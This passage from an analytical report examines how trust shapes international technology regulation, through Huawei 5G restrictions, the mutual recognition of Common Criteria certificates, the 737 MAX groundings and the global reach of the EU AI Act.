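| 2 | Open approach, with use likely in future | 23 | Brazil, South Korea, Turkey |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or operators choosing other suppliers | 23 | France, Germany, India |
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, United Kingdom |

They then used ordered logit, a statistical method that estimates how a country's characteristics affect its chance of falling into each category. They tested three groups of characteristics in separate models. The first group was economic size, military spending and distance from Beijing, which indicate how threatening China might seem to a country. The second measured the country's dependence on the United States for security, and the third measured its trade with China and the United States.

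The results were clearest for dependence on American protection. The percentages below are the predicted chances of full use and of a full ban, with the other characteristics in the same model held at their averages.

| Characteristic | Chance of full use | Chance of full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No formal alliance or partnership with the US | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Alliance or partnership | 20.4% | 6.0% |
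| Fewest US troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most US troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms imports from the US | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest share of arms from the US | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Trade with the United States had no detectable effect on decisions about Huawei, so countries do not appear to have rejected the company to protect their exports to America. Countries that got a larger share of their imports from China were more willing to use Huawei, but exports to China made no clear difference. Larger economies and bigger military spenders were more restrictive, perhaps because they could better withstand Chinese retaliation. Distance from Beijing did not matter, which offers little support for the idea that fear of China drove the decisions, although fear might lead a neighbour either to resist China or to try to please it.

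Li's (2024) master's thesis, *Technology War Frontier*, also found that arms supplies from great powers strongly influenced 5G policy. But neither result shows that trust was responsible, because allies may also act out of fear or common interest. Where trust did matter, it may have been trust in American intelligence about Huawei as much as distrust of China. Christie and colleagues measured none of these motives. They left out the part of the threat theory that concerns whether a country sees another's intentions as aggressive, because they considered it "virtually impossible to operationalize".

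The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of alliances. A country could get a 3 for signing a 5G security agreement with the United States, and the governments most likely to sign one were those that relied on American protection. Other countries got a 3 because their operators had chosen Ericsson or Nokia, possibly for commercial reasons. The three groups of characteristics were in separate models, covering 70, 68 and 52 countries, so the figures for troops are not adjusted for wealth or trade. The researchers kept the models small because there were too few countries to support many variables at once.

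Another problem is that the published table and the predicted percentages probably come from different versions of the analysis. The method places countries on a continuous scale of hostility to Huawei and estimates the cut points between categories. Four categories need three cut points, but the table lists five. That would fit a six-category version, which Christie and colleagues ran as a check and which gave similar results. The outermost cut points in the table are also 3.6 units apart for the security model, whereas the predicted percentages imply a gap of about 4. The direction of the result looks fairly safe, but the exact percentages are less so.

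Some countries depart sharply from the pattern. South Korea scored only 2, though it hosts one of the largest American forces abroad. Kuwait and Qatar, which host major American bases, were using Huawei without restrictions. Positions also changed soon after the study's cut-off date. In March 2022, Turkey's main telecoms company agreed to develop 5G with Huawei, and in May, Canada, which had scored 3, banned Huawei.

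### How Japan, Britain and Germany avoided saying no

Case studies can show what worried governments, which the statistics cannot. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023) compares Japan, Britain and Germany. All three were American allies with important trade links to China, and each had operators that had already invested in Huawei. None had a domestic company that could immediately replace Huawei, so protecting local industry does not explain their decisions well. The United States also had no manufacturer that competed directly with Huawei for European 5G contracts, which makes it less likely that Washington was mainly trying to win business.

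Each government moved towards excluding Huawei while avoiding an open decision to do so:

- **Japan** announced in December 2018 that it would consider security risks as well as price in government purchases. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied that the aim was to exclude any particular company. The government then told operators to take account of this policy if they wanted 5G frequencies, and all the main ones avoided Huawei.
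- **Britain** presented its ban as a technical consequence of American sanctions that it could not control.
- **Germany** divided the decision into a series of smaller rules, each of which made Huawei's participation less likely. In July 2024 its main operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace Chinese management software elsewhere by the end of 2029.

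Chinese officials warned Britain and Germany of economic retaliation. Australia, which openly banned Huawei in 2018, later sold less to China. Krolikowski and Hall argue that governments chose vague or indirect measures to protect their trade with China and their security relationship with the United States. In their view, pressure from China and the United States shaped how governments restricted Huawei, whatever those governments privately believed about the company.

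Japan moved faster partly because only one of its four main operators, Softbank, was using Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations. The Japanese government also allocates radio frequencies directly, which gave it more influence over what operators bought than Britain and Germany had, since they sell frequencies at auction. Security experts also disagreed more in Britain and Germany, where the agencies that knew Huawei's equipment best thought they could manage the risk.

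*Over two-thirds of thought leaders in Asia and Europe favor banning Huawei*, a survey from around 2020 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, comes closest to measuring elite opinion. It covers influential people in countries allied or partnered with the United States. Of these, 37 per cent wanted to ban Huawei from 5G but keep trading in telecoms components, and most of the other supporters of a ban wanted to stop that trade too. Support for a ban was somewhat lower among Americans, at 55 per cent, which suggests that the others were not simply following Washington.

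The survey predicts national policy poorly. British respondents were the least enthusiastic about a ban, yet Britain imposed one. Respondents in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia all favoured close economic ties with China, but Christie and colleagues gave Thailand a 1 and the other two countries a 3. Most Italian respondents wanted Huawei out of their 5G networks, even though Italians were the most likely to prefer neutrality between America and China. The survey measured which policy people wanted rather than whom they trusted, and the respondents did not necessarily make the decisions.

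### Huawei's and China's objections

Huawei has always said that it is independent and could resist pressure from the Chinese government. It pointed to the British centre as proof of its openness, and in 2018 it announced a laboratory in Germany where operators and regulators could read its source code. Few suppliers have let a foreign government inspect their products so closely, but Huawei got little credit for it.

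The Chinese government accuses its critics of using security as an excuse to keep Chinese companies out. In June 2026 it complained at the World Trade Organization about proposed EU rules on "non-technical risks". The Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) calls this category unreasonable and arbitrary. The following month, China's trade promotion council said the EU should judge technology by its performance and remove provisions aimed at particular countries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026).

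This complaint is partly justified. The British inspectors attributed Huawei's faults to poor engineering rather than the Chinese state, and rules based on a supplier's home country penalise it for something it cannot change. But a performance test covers only the equipment as it is that day, and an operator also needs to know about every later update. Mutual recognition of security tests would not solve this problem. China also weakened its case by threatening to punish buyers who refused Huawei, because buyers worried that China might use their dependence on the company against them.

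### The EU's attempt to make restrictions compulsory

The voluntary toolbox left each EU country to decide how strict to be. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) describes the proposal as the natural next step after the toolbox. The draft covered 18 sectors, including telecoms, energy and transport. It would have let the Commission designate a country as a cybersecurity risk, after which the EU could have treated suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk and excluded them from essential infrastructure. Once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have had up to 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from the most important parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

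Seventeen European telecoms chief executives objected in September that the rules could cost their industry up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). They had an interest in a high estimate, but replacing working equipment is expensive. Politicians disagreed about the deadline. The European Parliament wanted to shorten it to two years, while Spain wanted up to four, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* describes a proposal by member states to vary the deadline by the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

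In late November, EU member states dropped the plan to designate countries as cyber security risks because they feared economic retaliation from China. They kept the power to restrict individual suppliers, and the EU is still trying to remove Huawei from critical systems (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*). The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

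The retreat resembles what Japan, Britain and Germany had each done separately. European governments still distrusted Huawei enough to want it out of their networks, but they were unwilling to say they distrusted China because its market was so large. The cost of replacing equipment affected the law's deadline. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. If it allows action only against companies, regulators will have to explain why Huawei itself is a high risk. Poor software could justify demanding repairs, but a permanent exclusion would be hard to defend without referring to the Chinese government.

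## When countries accept each other's safety tests

Britain relied on a dedicated centre to inspect one company's products. No country could do that for everything it imports, so governments often accept another country's tests. They do this for the security of IT products, under the Common Criteria scheme, and for the safety of airliners. Airliners provide some of the best evidence that trust matters. Over three days in March 2019, regulators around the world stopped relying on American judgement of the Boeing 737 MAX, although airlines needed Boeing's aircraft as much as before.

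A regulator that accepts a foreign test gives up its own check, so it has to decide when a second test is worth paying for. Let *p* be the chance that the foreign tester missed a serious fault, *r* the chance that a second test would find it, *L* the loss if nobody did, and *C* the cost of testing again. A second test is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

As an invented example, suppose *r* is 0.5, *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 10. A regulator that trusts the foreign tester and puts *p* at 0.01 expects a second test to save 5. This is less than *C*, so it accepts the foreign result. If it trusts the tester less and puts *p* at 0.05, the expected saving is 25 and it tests again. But if *L* is only 100, the expected saving at that *p* is 2.5, so it accepts the result despite its lower trust.

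### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, smartcards and operating systems. The United States and its allies developed them in the mid-1990s to replace their separate national schemes. Under the American scheme, the NSA tested products itself, which could take two or three years. European countries let manufacturers choose and pay a licensed laboratory. The Common Criteria followed the European model, as Anderson (2020) explains in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook.

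An evaluation usually starts from a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for a type of product. The manufacturer adapts these requirements to its product in a document called a security target. A laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a national body issues the certificate. This body is typically the defensive arm of the country's signals intelligence agency, so a government that accepts a foreign certificate is often relying on a foreign intelligence service.

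The evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. At EAL1, the laboratory only tests whether the security functions work. At EAL2, which ISO calls "structurally tested", it also considers the product's design. EAL7 requires a mathematical proof that the design meets its requirements. Commercial products rarely go beyond EAL4, and in 2020 only 85 of 1,472 certified products had reached EAL6 or above.

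A product with a high evaluation level can still be insecure, because the manufacturer can have the laboratory evaluate the code that starts a device and leave out most of the operating system. Certificates also cover a particular version of a product, and Anderson argues that the scheme works poorly for products that receive security updates every month.

### Which countries issue and accept certificates

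Governments recognise one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which dates from 1999. The Common Criteria website lists 36 members. Half issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, France, Japan, India, South Korea, Turkey and Qatar. The other half only accept them, including the United Kingdom, Israel, Ukraine, Indonesia and Pakistan.

Members of the arrangement don't need to be on friendly terms. Pakistan has agreed to recognise certificates that India issues, and India took the chair of the arrangement's development board in 2026, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). This recognition is a weak sign of trust, because it doesn't oblige a Pakistani ministry to buy a firewall that India has certified.

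China, Russia and Brazil are not members. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, named the militarisation of cyberspace as one obstacle to the Common Criteria becoming a global standard. That could explain why China and Russia are not members, but it is less likely to explain Brazil's absence. The membership list doesn't show whether any of the three tried to join.

Some countries changed their status in Common Criteria for reasons unrelated to trust. Singapore left in 2015 because it lacked the resources to take part properly, rejoined the following year and began issuing certificates in 2019. Britain stopped issuing them the same year. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw little demand for certification and thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. Britain still recognises other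 members' certificates.

### Why the 2014 revision limited recognition

Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4. In September 2014 they agreed to recognise most products only up to EAL2, after a three-year transition. They still fully recognise certificates up to EAL4 if the product meets a "collaborative" protection profile, written jointly by governments, manufacturers and laboratories. Otherwise, members treat a certificate at EAL3 or higher as EAL2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

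The official aim was to make ordinary products more secure without making them late or expensive, and to make results "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective". Comparability was a real problem. A presentation at the smartcard conference CARDIS (2012) warned that EAL4 might not mean the same for a smartcard as for a larger product. It also listed consistency between countries and laboratories as a challenge, especially as more countries began to issue certificates. The testing company atsec (2013) complained that the arrangement did not specify how competent laboratories and national bodies had to be, and had no detailed procedures for overseeing them.

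Anderson wrote that evaluators in Germany had a reputation for being almost impossibly strict, those in the Netherlands were in the middle, and Spain let its laboratories go easy on manufacturers. Nobody inside the system could say so publicly without causing a diplomatic incident. The EAL2 limit avoided this difficulty by applying to every country, much as EU governments later avoided designating China as a cybersecurity risk. There is no direct evidence that this was the motive, and two members, whom CCRA (2012) does not name, objected to the limit when the management committee discussed it in 2012.

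The doubts seem to have been more about competence and consistency than about hostile intentions. The committee proposed the limit in September 2012, nine months before the first Snowden disclosures, so it was not reacting to them. Germany and France signed the revised arrangement a year after the disclosures and kept recognising American certificates. They may have had little reason to stop, since nobody expects an EAL2 certificate to rule out a flaw that an intelligence agency has carefully hidden.

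Collaborative profiles were meant to make recognition safer by having every laboratory check the same things. The first appeared in February 2015, for network devices, firewalls and disk encryption. By 2020 Anderson thought manufacturers outside Europe had captured the process. His example was the fax machine certified as "secure", which does not encrypt faxes and only behaves as a fax machine should. A shared method makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't help much if the tests are easy to pass.

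### European recognition at higher levels

A smaller group of European countries, SOG-IS, continued to recognise higher levels among themselves and, under their agreement (SOG-IS 2010), kept a list of certification bodies that met their rules. A German smartcard certified at EAL4 without a collaborative profile could therefore count as EAL4 in France but only as EAL2 in Japan. Anderson describes the group as an informal cartel of intelligence agency representatives who kept evaluations of such devices honest for a while, although companies and countries later gamed the system in Europe too.

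Trust could explain the difference between France and Japan, because officials in a small group can get to know one another's laboratories. But the European countries also shared a single market and had smartcard manufacturers to support, which gave them commercial reasons to recognise one another's certificates.

The EU has now replaced this voluntary arrangement with a law. The European Commission based its new scheme, the EUCC, on the SOG-IS agreement, and certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. The scheme has two grades: "substantial" covers the two lowest of five steps in a test of resistance to attack, and "high" covers the other three (Viou, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that products remain subject to monitoring while their certificates are valid, which partly answers the complaint about software updates.

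According to atsec, older national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. A government that doubted another member state's laboratories could stay out of SOG-IS. It can't stay out of the EUCC, so it has to rely on the EU's rules for accrediting laboratories and certification bodies. The wider arrangement continues alongside the EUCC, and Sweden's certification body, CSEC, has published procedures for using both.

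### How other regulators relied on the FAA

Aircraft regulators had gone much further in relying on one another, even though a mistake could kill hundreds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies those of its main competitor, Airbus. Under a 2008 agreement between the United States and the EU, each agency then "validates" the other's decisions without repeating all the work. *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that this saves both agencies staff time and helps manufacturers sell abroad sooner. The two agencies had first satisfied themselves that their standards and procedures were compatible.

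The FAA in turn let Boeing's own employees do many of the checks. EASA also relies on manufacturers, but its engineers examine the technical basis of the findings they select for review. The FAA checked that the paperwork was complete and reviewed high-risk areas, but did not usually examine the technical basis independently. GAO could not tell whether either approach produced safer aircraft.

Both agencies approved the first 737 MAX model in March 2017. Boeing had added new software, called MCAS, to meet rules on how the aircraft handles close to a stall. MCAS could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed such a failure as less dangerous than it was, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. Many pilots did not know the software existed.

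EASA had examined the new engines, the cockpit displays and other features that Boeing and the FAA had pointed out. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that MCAS "was not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical. MCAS was therefore a hidden weakness, though nobody had planted it. Better analysis under the same written standards should have revealed the danger, so the standards were not the main problem.

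### The groundings of March 2019

Regulators reacted very differently to the two crashes:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders changes to the flight manual. EASA adopts the order the same day |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft. The FAA tells other regulators that it is reviewing planned changes to MCAS |
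| 12 March 2019 | EASA suspends all 737 MAX flights in Europe |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada and the United States ground the aircraft |

Britain and Australia also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, a move that Fortune (2019) described as a break with convention. The FAA at first saw "no basis" for a grounding but changed its position after receiving new evidence from the crash site, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

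In four months, EASA went from copying an FAA order the day the FAA issued it to overruling the FAA's judgement. Market size and lock-in cannot explain this shift, because they barely changed in that time. Boeing and Airbus were still the two largest makers of airliners, airlines had ordered thousands of MAX jets, and China alone had 97 in service. Boeing lost $18.7 billion in sales by March 2020, but because of the crashes and the grounding.

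The groundings still don't measure trust in the FAA alone, because two new airliners of the same model had crashed in similar circumstances within five months. Even a regulator that fully trusted the FAA might have grounded the MAX as a precaution while investigators examined the wreckage. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, at first refused to ground it and said he would happily fly on one. He changed his mind on 13 March because of new data, according to Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*. Regulators' demands before letting the aircraft fly again are better evidence of how far they trusted the FAA.

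### What EASA demanded for itself

On 1 April 2019 EASA told the FAA what it intended to examine. EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, later set out four conditions for the aircraft's return. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes without delegating anything to the FAA. It also had to carry out a broader review of the aircraft's safety-critical systems, which the 2008 agreement had left to the FAA. Investigators had to understand both accidents sufficiently, and pilots had to receive proper training.

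Ky expected other regulators to want a second opinion too. "It was not like this a year ago," he told members of the European Parliament, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). He said he respected the FAA's staff and their ethics but wanted them to change their methods.

The second review found a problem that the original certification should have caught. A failure in one wire bundle could have moved the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch without a command from the pilots. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

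The two agencies largely agreed. The FAA published its approval in November 2020 and EASA followed in January 2021. EASA (2020) required the same changes to the aircraft, but it also allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning and temporarily banned autopilot for certain high-precision landings. About 20 of its experts had worked on the case for about 20 months, which is 33 person-years if they worked on it full-time. EASA did all this work to reach nearly the same answer as the FAA, which suggests that its confidence in the FAA had fallen a long way.

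In January 2021, Ky said that EASA had been getting less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved and that it had "stopped this trend" (AIN (2021)). EASA would now also make its own assessments of other American aircraft. According to Travel Weekly, Ky said that Boeing's new 777X had also raised questions about how the two agencies worked together. None of these aircraft had crashed because of MCAS, so precaution cannot easily explain the change, which was a response to what EASA had learned about American certification.

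However, EASA also promised closer scrutiny of aircraft from Canada and Brazil, according to The National. It may have concluded that it had relied too much on foreign regulators in general, or it may have found it easier to treat them all alike. The idea that EASA was protecting Airbus is less convincing, because Airbus needs the FAA to accept EASA's approvals, and its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, had repeatedly worried that the two agencies would diverge.

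### China and the trade dispute

China had traditionally followed the FAA, so its decision to act first was unusual. Chinese officials and pilots told the South China Morning Post that American officials and Boeing had given evasive answers to their safety questions for months after the Lion Air crash. Their accounts are direct evidence of lost trust, although the officials had an interest in presenting the decision this way.

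China was also negotiating over trade with the United States when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The grounding might have given Beijing extra leverage, according to Oman Observer's *China's 737 move shows growing global aviation clout* (2019). But Britain and Australia, which had no such dispute, grounded the aircraft a day or so later, so China would probably have done the same even on good terms with Washington.

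The trade dispute better explains how long China kept the aircraft grounded. Its regulator required that the new design pass its inspection, that pilots be adequately trained, and that investigators establish the causes and show that the changes worked. These conditions were similar to EASA's, but China did not approve the changes until December 2021, over ten months after EASA. It required much the same software, wiring and manual updates, according to ch-aviation, and kept a separate ban on flights in its airspace for the time being.

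In the summer of 2021 Boeing sent an aircraft to Shanghai to demonstrate the changes, but according to AirInsight it made only one flight there before returning to Seattle. Any technical work the Chinese regulator did in the extra months did not lead to very different requirements. Politics may explain some of the delay, but the regulator may also have wanted to show that it could reach its own decision.

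### How much deference returned

It is unclear how far EASA had gone back to relying on the FAA by 2026. Neither side abandoned the 2008 agreement. In June 2022 GAO reported that the two agencies were still working towards greater reliance on each other, while the FAA was reviewing its own certification process. In Aviation Week's *Ky*, an interview after the crisis, the EASA director said the agreement was flexible enough for both sides to get the level of safety they wanted, and that the agencies had become closer after difficult discussions.

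Neither source shows EASA returning to its earlier, smaller role in American projects. In 2021 Ky predicted that the process would "never be completely the same". We also can't infer much about trust from the agreement's survival, since Boeing and Airbus both need it to sell aircraft across the Atlantic.

### What makes recognition last

Common standards did not prevent the failure over the 737 MAX. EASA and the FAA had compatible rules, but EASA did not know it needed to look at MCAS. A country that accepts foreign tests therefore needs to know what is new or risky about a product and what the tester left out. This also applies to Common Criteria certificates, since a manufacturer can leave the weakest part of a product out of the evaluation.

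It also helps if countries can examine one another's testers. Foreign regulators, including EASA, joined a panel investigating how the FAA had let Boeing oversee parts of its own certification, but only after 346 people had died. Regular audits might have revealed the problem earlier. They are especially important when a company can influence its tester. Boeing could do so through its employees' role in certification, and IT manufacturers can when they choose and pay the laboratory.

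The right to test again lets a country withdraw its trust without leaving the agreement. EASA could take back work it had delegated to the FAA and still rely on the FAA for much else. The right is of little use to a country without experts to do the tests. Even EASA, with a staff of 800, could not check every piece of software analysis. Smaller countries have to choose whose tests to believe, or share the work, as governments have begun to do in joint tests of AI models. In March 2019, smaller countries that doubted the FAA could follow China or Europe. If the FAA had been the only regulator able to assess a modern airliner, they would have had to decide with much less information.

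## The EU AI Act and public trust in AI regulators

Under the EU's AI Act, most companies decide for themselves whether a high-risk AI product meets the rules, much as the FAA let Boeing's employees check the company's aircraft. European leaders hoped the Act would spread abroad as the GDPR had. Most of the leading American developers agreed to follow an EU code for their general-purpose models, but few governments have copied the Act. Public distrust of the EU probably isn't the reason, since a survey of 25 countries found that more people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively than trusted the United States or China.

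### What the Act requires and when

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

A company that provides a high-risk system must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also document how the system works, make sure people can oversee it and keep monitoring it after sale. Crum (2025) points out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that providers largely certify themselves, and that national authorities check products once they are on the market.

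General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have too many uses to classify this way, so the EU added separate rules for them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act treats a model as a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then also test it, reduce any dangers and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Fines for the worst breaches of the Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

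The rules take effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules. The Commission can start fining developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit |
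| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover |

The rules on hiring, education and credit were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force six days before that deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the responsible standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Other governments could therefore copy the Act's general duties, but most of the technical detail did not exist yet.

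### What researchers predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast three months before ChatGPT appeared and almost two years before the EU adopted the Act. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant versions of some products outside the EU too, a de facto Brussels effect, because developing two versions would be expensive. They expected this for medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional.

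They also suggested that customers outside Europe might take compliance with EU rules as a sign that a product was trustworthy, which would give companies another reason to sell the compliant version everywhere. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted a more limited effect, with little change to systems that companies tailor to local customers.

Nobody can properly check the forecast for high-risk products until the first rules for them apply in December 2027. Researchers disagree about how easily companies can separate the European market from the rest. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models and that most others build on them, so a separate European version would often cost too much. Crum replies that customers can easily swap one AI model for another and companies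 already adapt their applications to different countries.

Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to different products. A developer that trains one model for the whole world will probably run the same safety tests for everyone. A company that sells a hiring tool, however, could provide human review in Paris and leave it out in Chicago. If so, the Act will influence general-purpose models more than the high-risk products that the 2022 forecast focused on.

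Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that countries with strong trade links to the EU would be especially likely to adopt laws similar to the EU's. They also thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. This part of their forecast can now be checked.

### How other countries' laws compare

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, five months after the EU published its AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, describes the Korean law as borrowing the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its heavy checks before launch. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government. China has several sets of AI rules, summarised in *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO.

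| Provision | EU | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine practices | None comparable | None | Uses of algorithms that might disrupt social or economic order |
| Checks before release | Risk management and a conformity assessment for high-risk systems | A risk review for "high-impact" systems, with optional outside certification | None required | Registration and safety checks for public generative AI services |
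| AI-generated content | Disclosure and marking | Disclosure and labelling | No binding duty | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | ₩30 million, about €21,000 | None | Set by several separate laws |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million under the EU Act, about 33,000 times the Korean maximum. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, so its rules for high-impact systems began almost two years before the EU's rules for similar uses. China's rules for generative AI date from August 2023, before the EU had agreed on the Act's final text, so they are hard to describe as copies of it.

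South Korea had rewritten its data protection law to win an adequacy decision from the EU. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. A Korean company that sells a high-risk system in Europe has to meet the Act's requirements regardless of Korean law, so the Korean government gains little market access by copying them. This probably explains much of the difference between the two cases, which could have arisen without any change in South Korea's opinion of European regulators.

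Among the countries CEPA examined, Peru had followed the EU most clearly. It had two AI laws, though analysts doubted it could enforce them. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024 that divides AI systems by level of risk, but industry had already persuaded legislators to weaken some provisions. A similar Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

Norway and Switzerland are both rich neighbours that trade heavily with the EU, but only Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law. Switzerland rejected the EU's approach and chose smaller changes based on a Council of Europe treaty on AI. A treaty obligation explains this difference better than trade or trust, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members have agreed to adopt most single-market laws, and Switzerland is not a member.

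CEPA gives several reasons why more countries did not copy the Act: it is complicated, it imposes large costs before a product goes on sale, and the EU moved before international talks on AI had produced common rules. None of these reasons involves distrust of the EU's motives. As with the GDPR, a government needs little trust in the EU to copy the text, and can reject it for reasons unrelated to trust.

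### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies, outside experts and campaign groups helped draft it under the AI Office's direction. The Commission treats the code as a practical way to comply with the Act, although following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

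The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and accused the EU of overreach. ITPro's *EU's AI legislation aims to protect businesses from IP theft* quotes Meta as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The main Chinese developers were not on the list.

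These choices reveal little about trust. The Act binds every developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, so a company that signs the code is mostly choosing how to show that it complies. Meta, which did not sign, has to show it another way. The EU sponsored all three chapters of the code and xAI signed only one, so xAI judged the code by its content. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation attributed American companies' cooperation to their wish to keep selling in Europe.

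Signing is also weak evidence of what companies do afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* accuses large developers of evading the Act's binding duty to publish a summary of their training data.

### What company disclosures show

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, works with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, to collect data on how companies govern AI. Their joint report covers 2,972 companies, and the Foundation's separate analysis of the Act covers 2,973. A language model extracted only explicit statements from the companies' public documents. Staff checked at least a tenth of the results, and companies could correct their own entries.

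Of the 2,972 companies, only 13 per cent (about 386) said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent (about 205) named the EU Act, and 47 per cent of the companies that named it (about 96) had their headquarters outside the EU. The 47 per cent figure got the most attention, but it is a share of only about 205 companies.

One page of the report gives a figure of 28.7 per cent for companies that followed a framework, which would more than double these numbers. But the report's figures for individual industries fit only the lower percentage. The share was 34.4 per cent in communication services, the industry most likely to name a framework, and below 15 per cent in most industries.

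Hajdari's regional percentages make it possible to estimate how common such citations were:

| Headquarters | Companies in the sample | Citing the Act (estimate) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Up to 676 | 109 | At least 16% |
| North America | 600 | 38 | 6% |
| Asia | 1,279 | 27 | 2% |

Most of the remaining citations came from British, Swiss and Norwegian companies. Technology companies made up nearly 40 per cent of the non-EU companies that cited the Act, and about one in five American technology companies in the sample cited it. The Foundation concluded that the effect was "concentrated where market incentives to align are strongest".

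The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results that people use there. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but a headquarters outside the EU is not enough to show that. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the Act's legal reach abroad from imitation by other countries' legislatures. The same distinction matters for companies, because an American bank that cites the Act may be complying with it in Frankfurt rather than adopting it voluntarily.

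A citation shows that a company knows about the Act and is willing to be publicly associated with it, but not that the company complies or has changed anything for customers outside Europe. Only 12.4 per cent of all the companies reported a policy ensuring that a person oversees their AI systems. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

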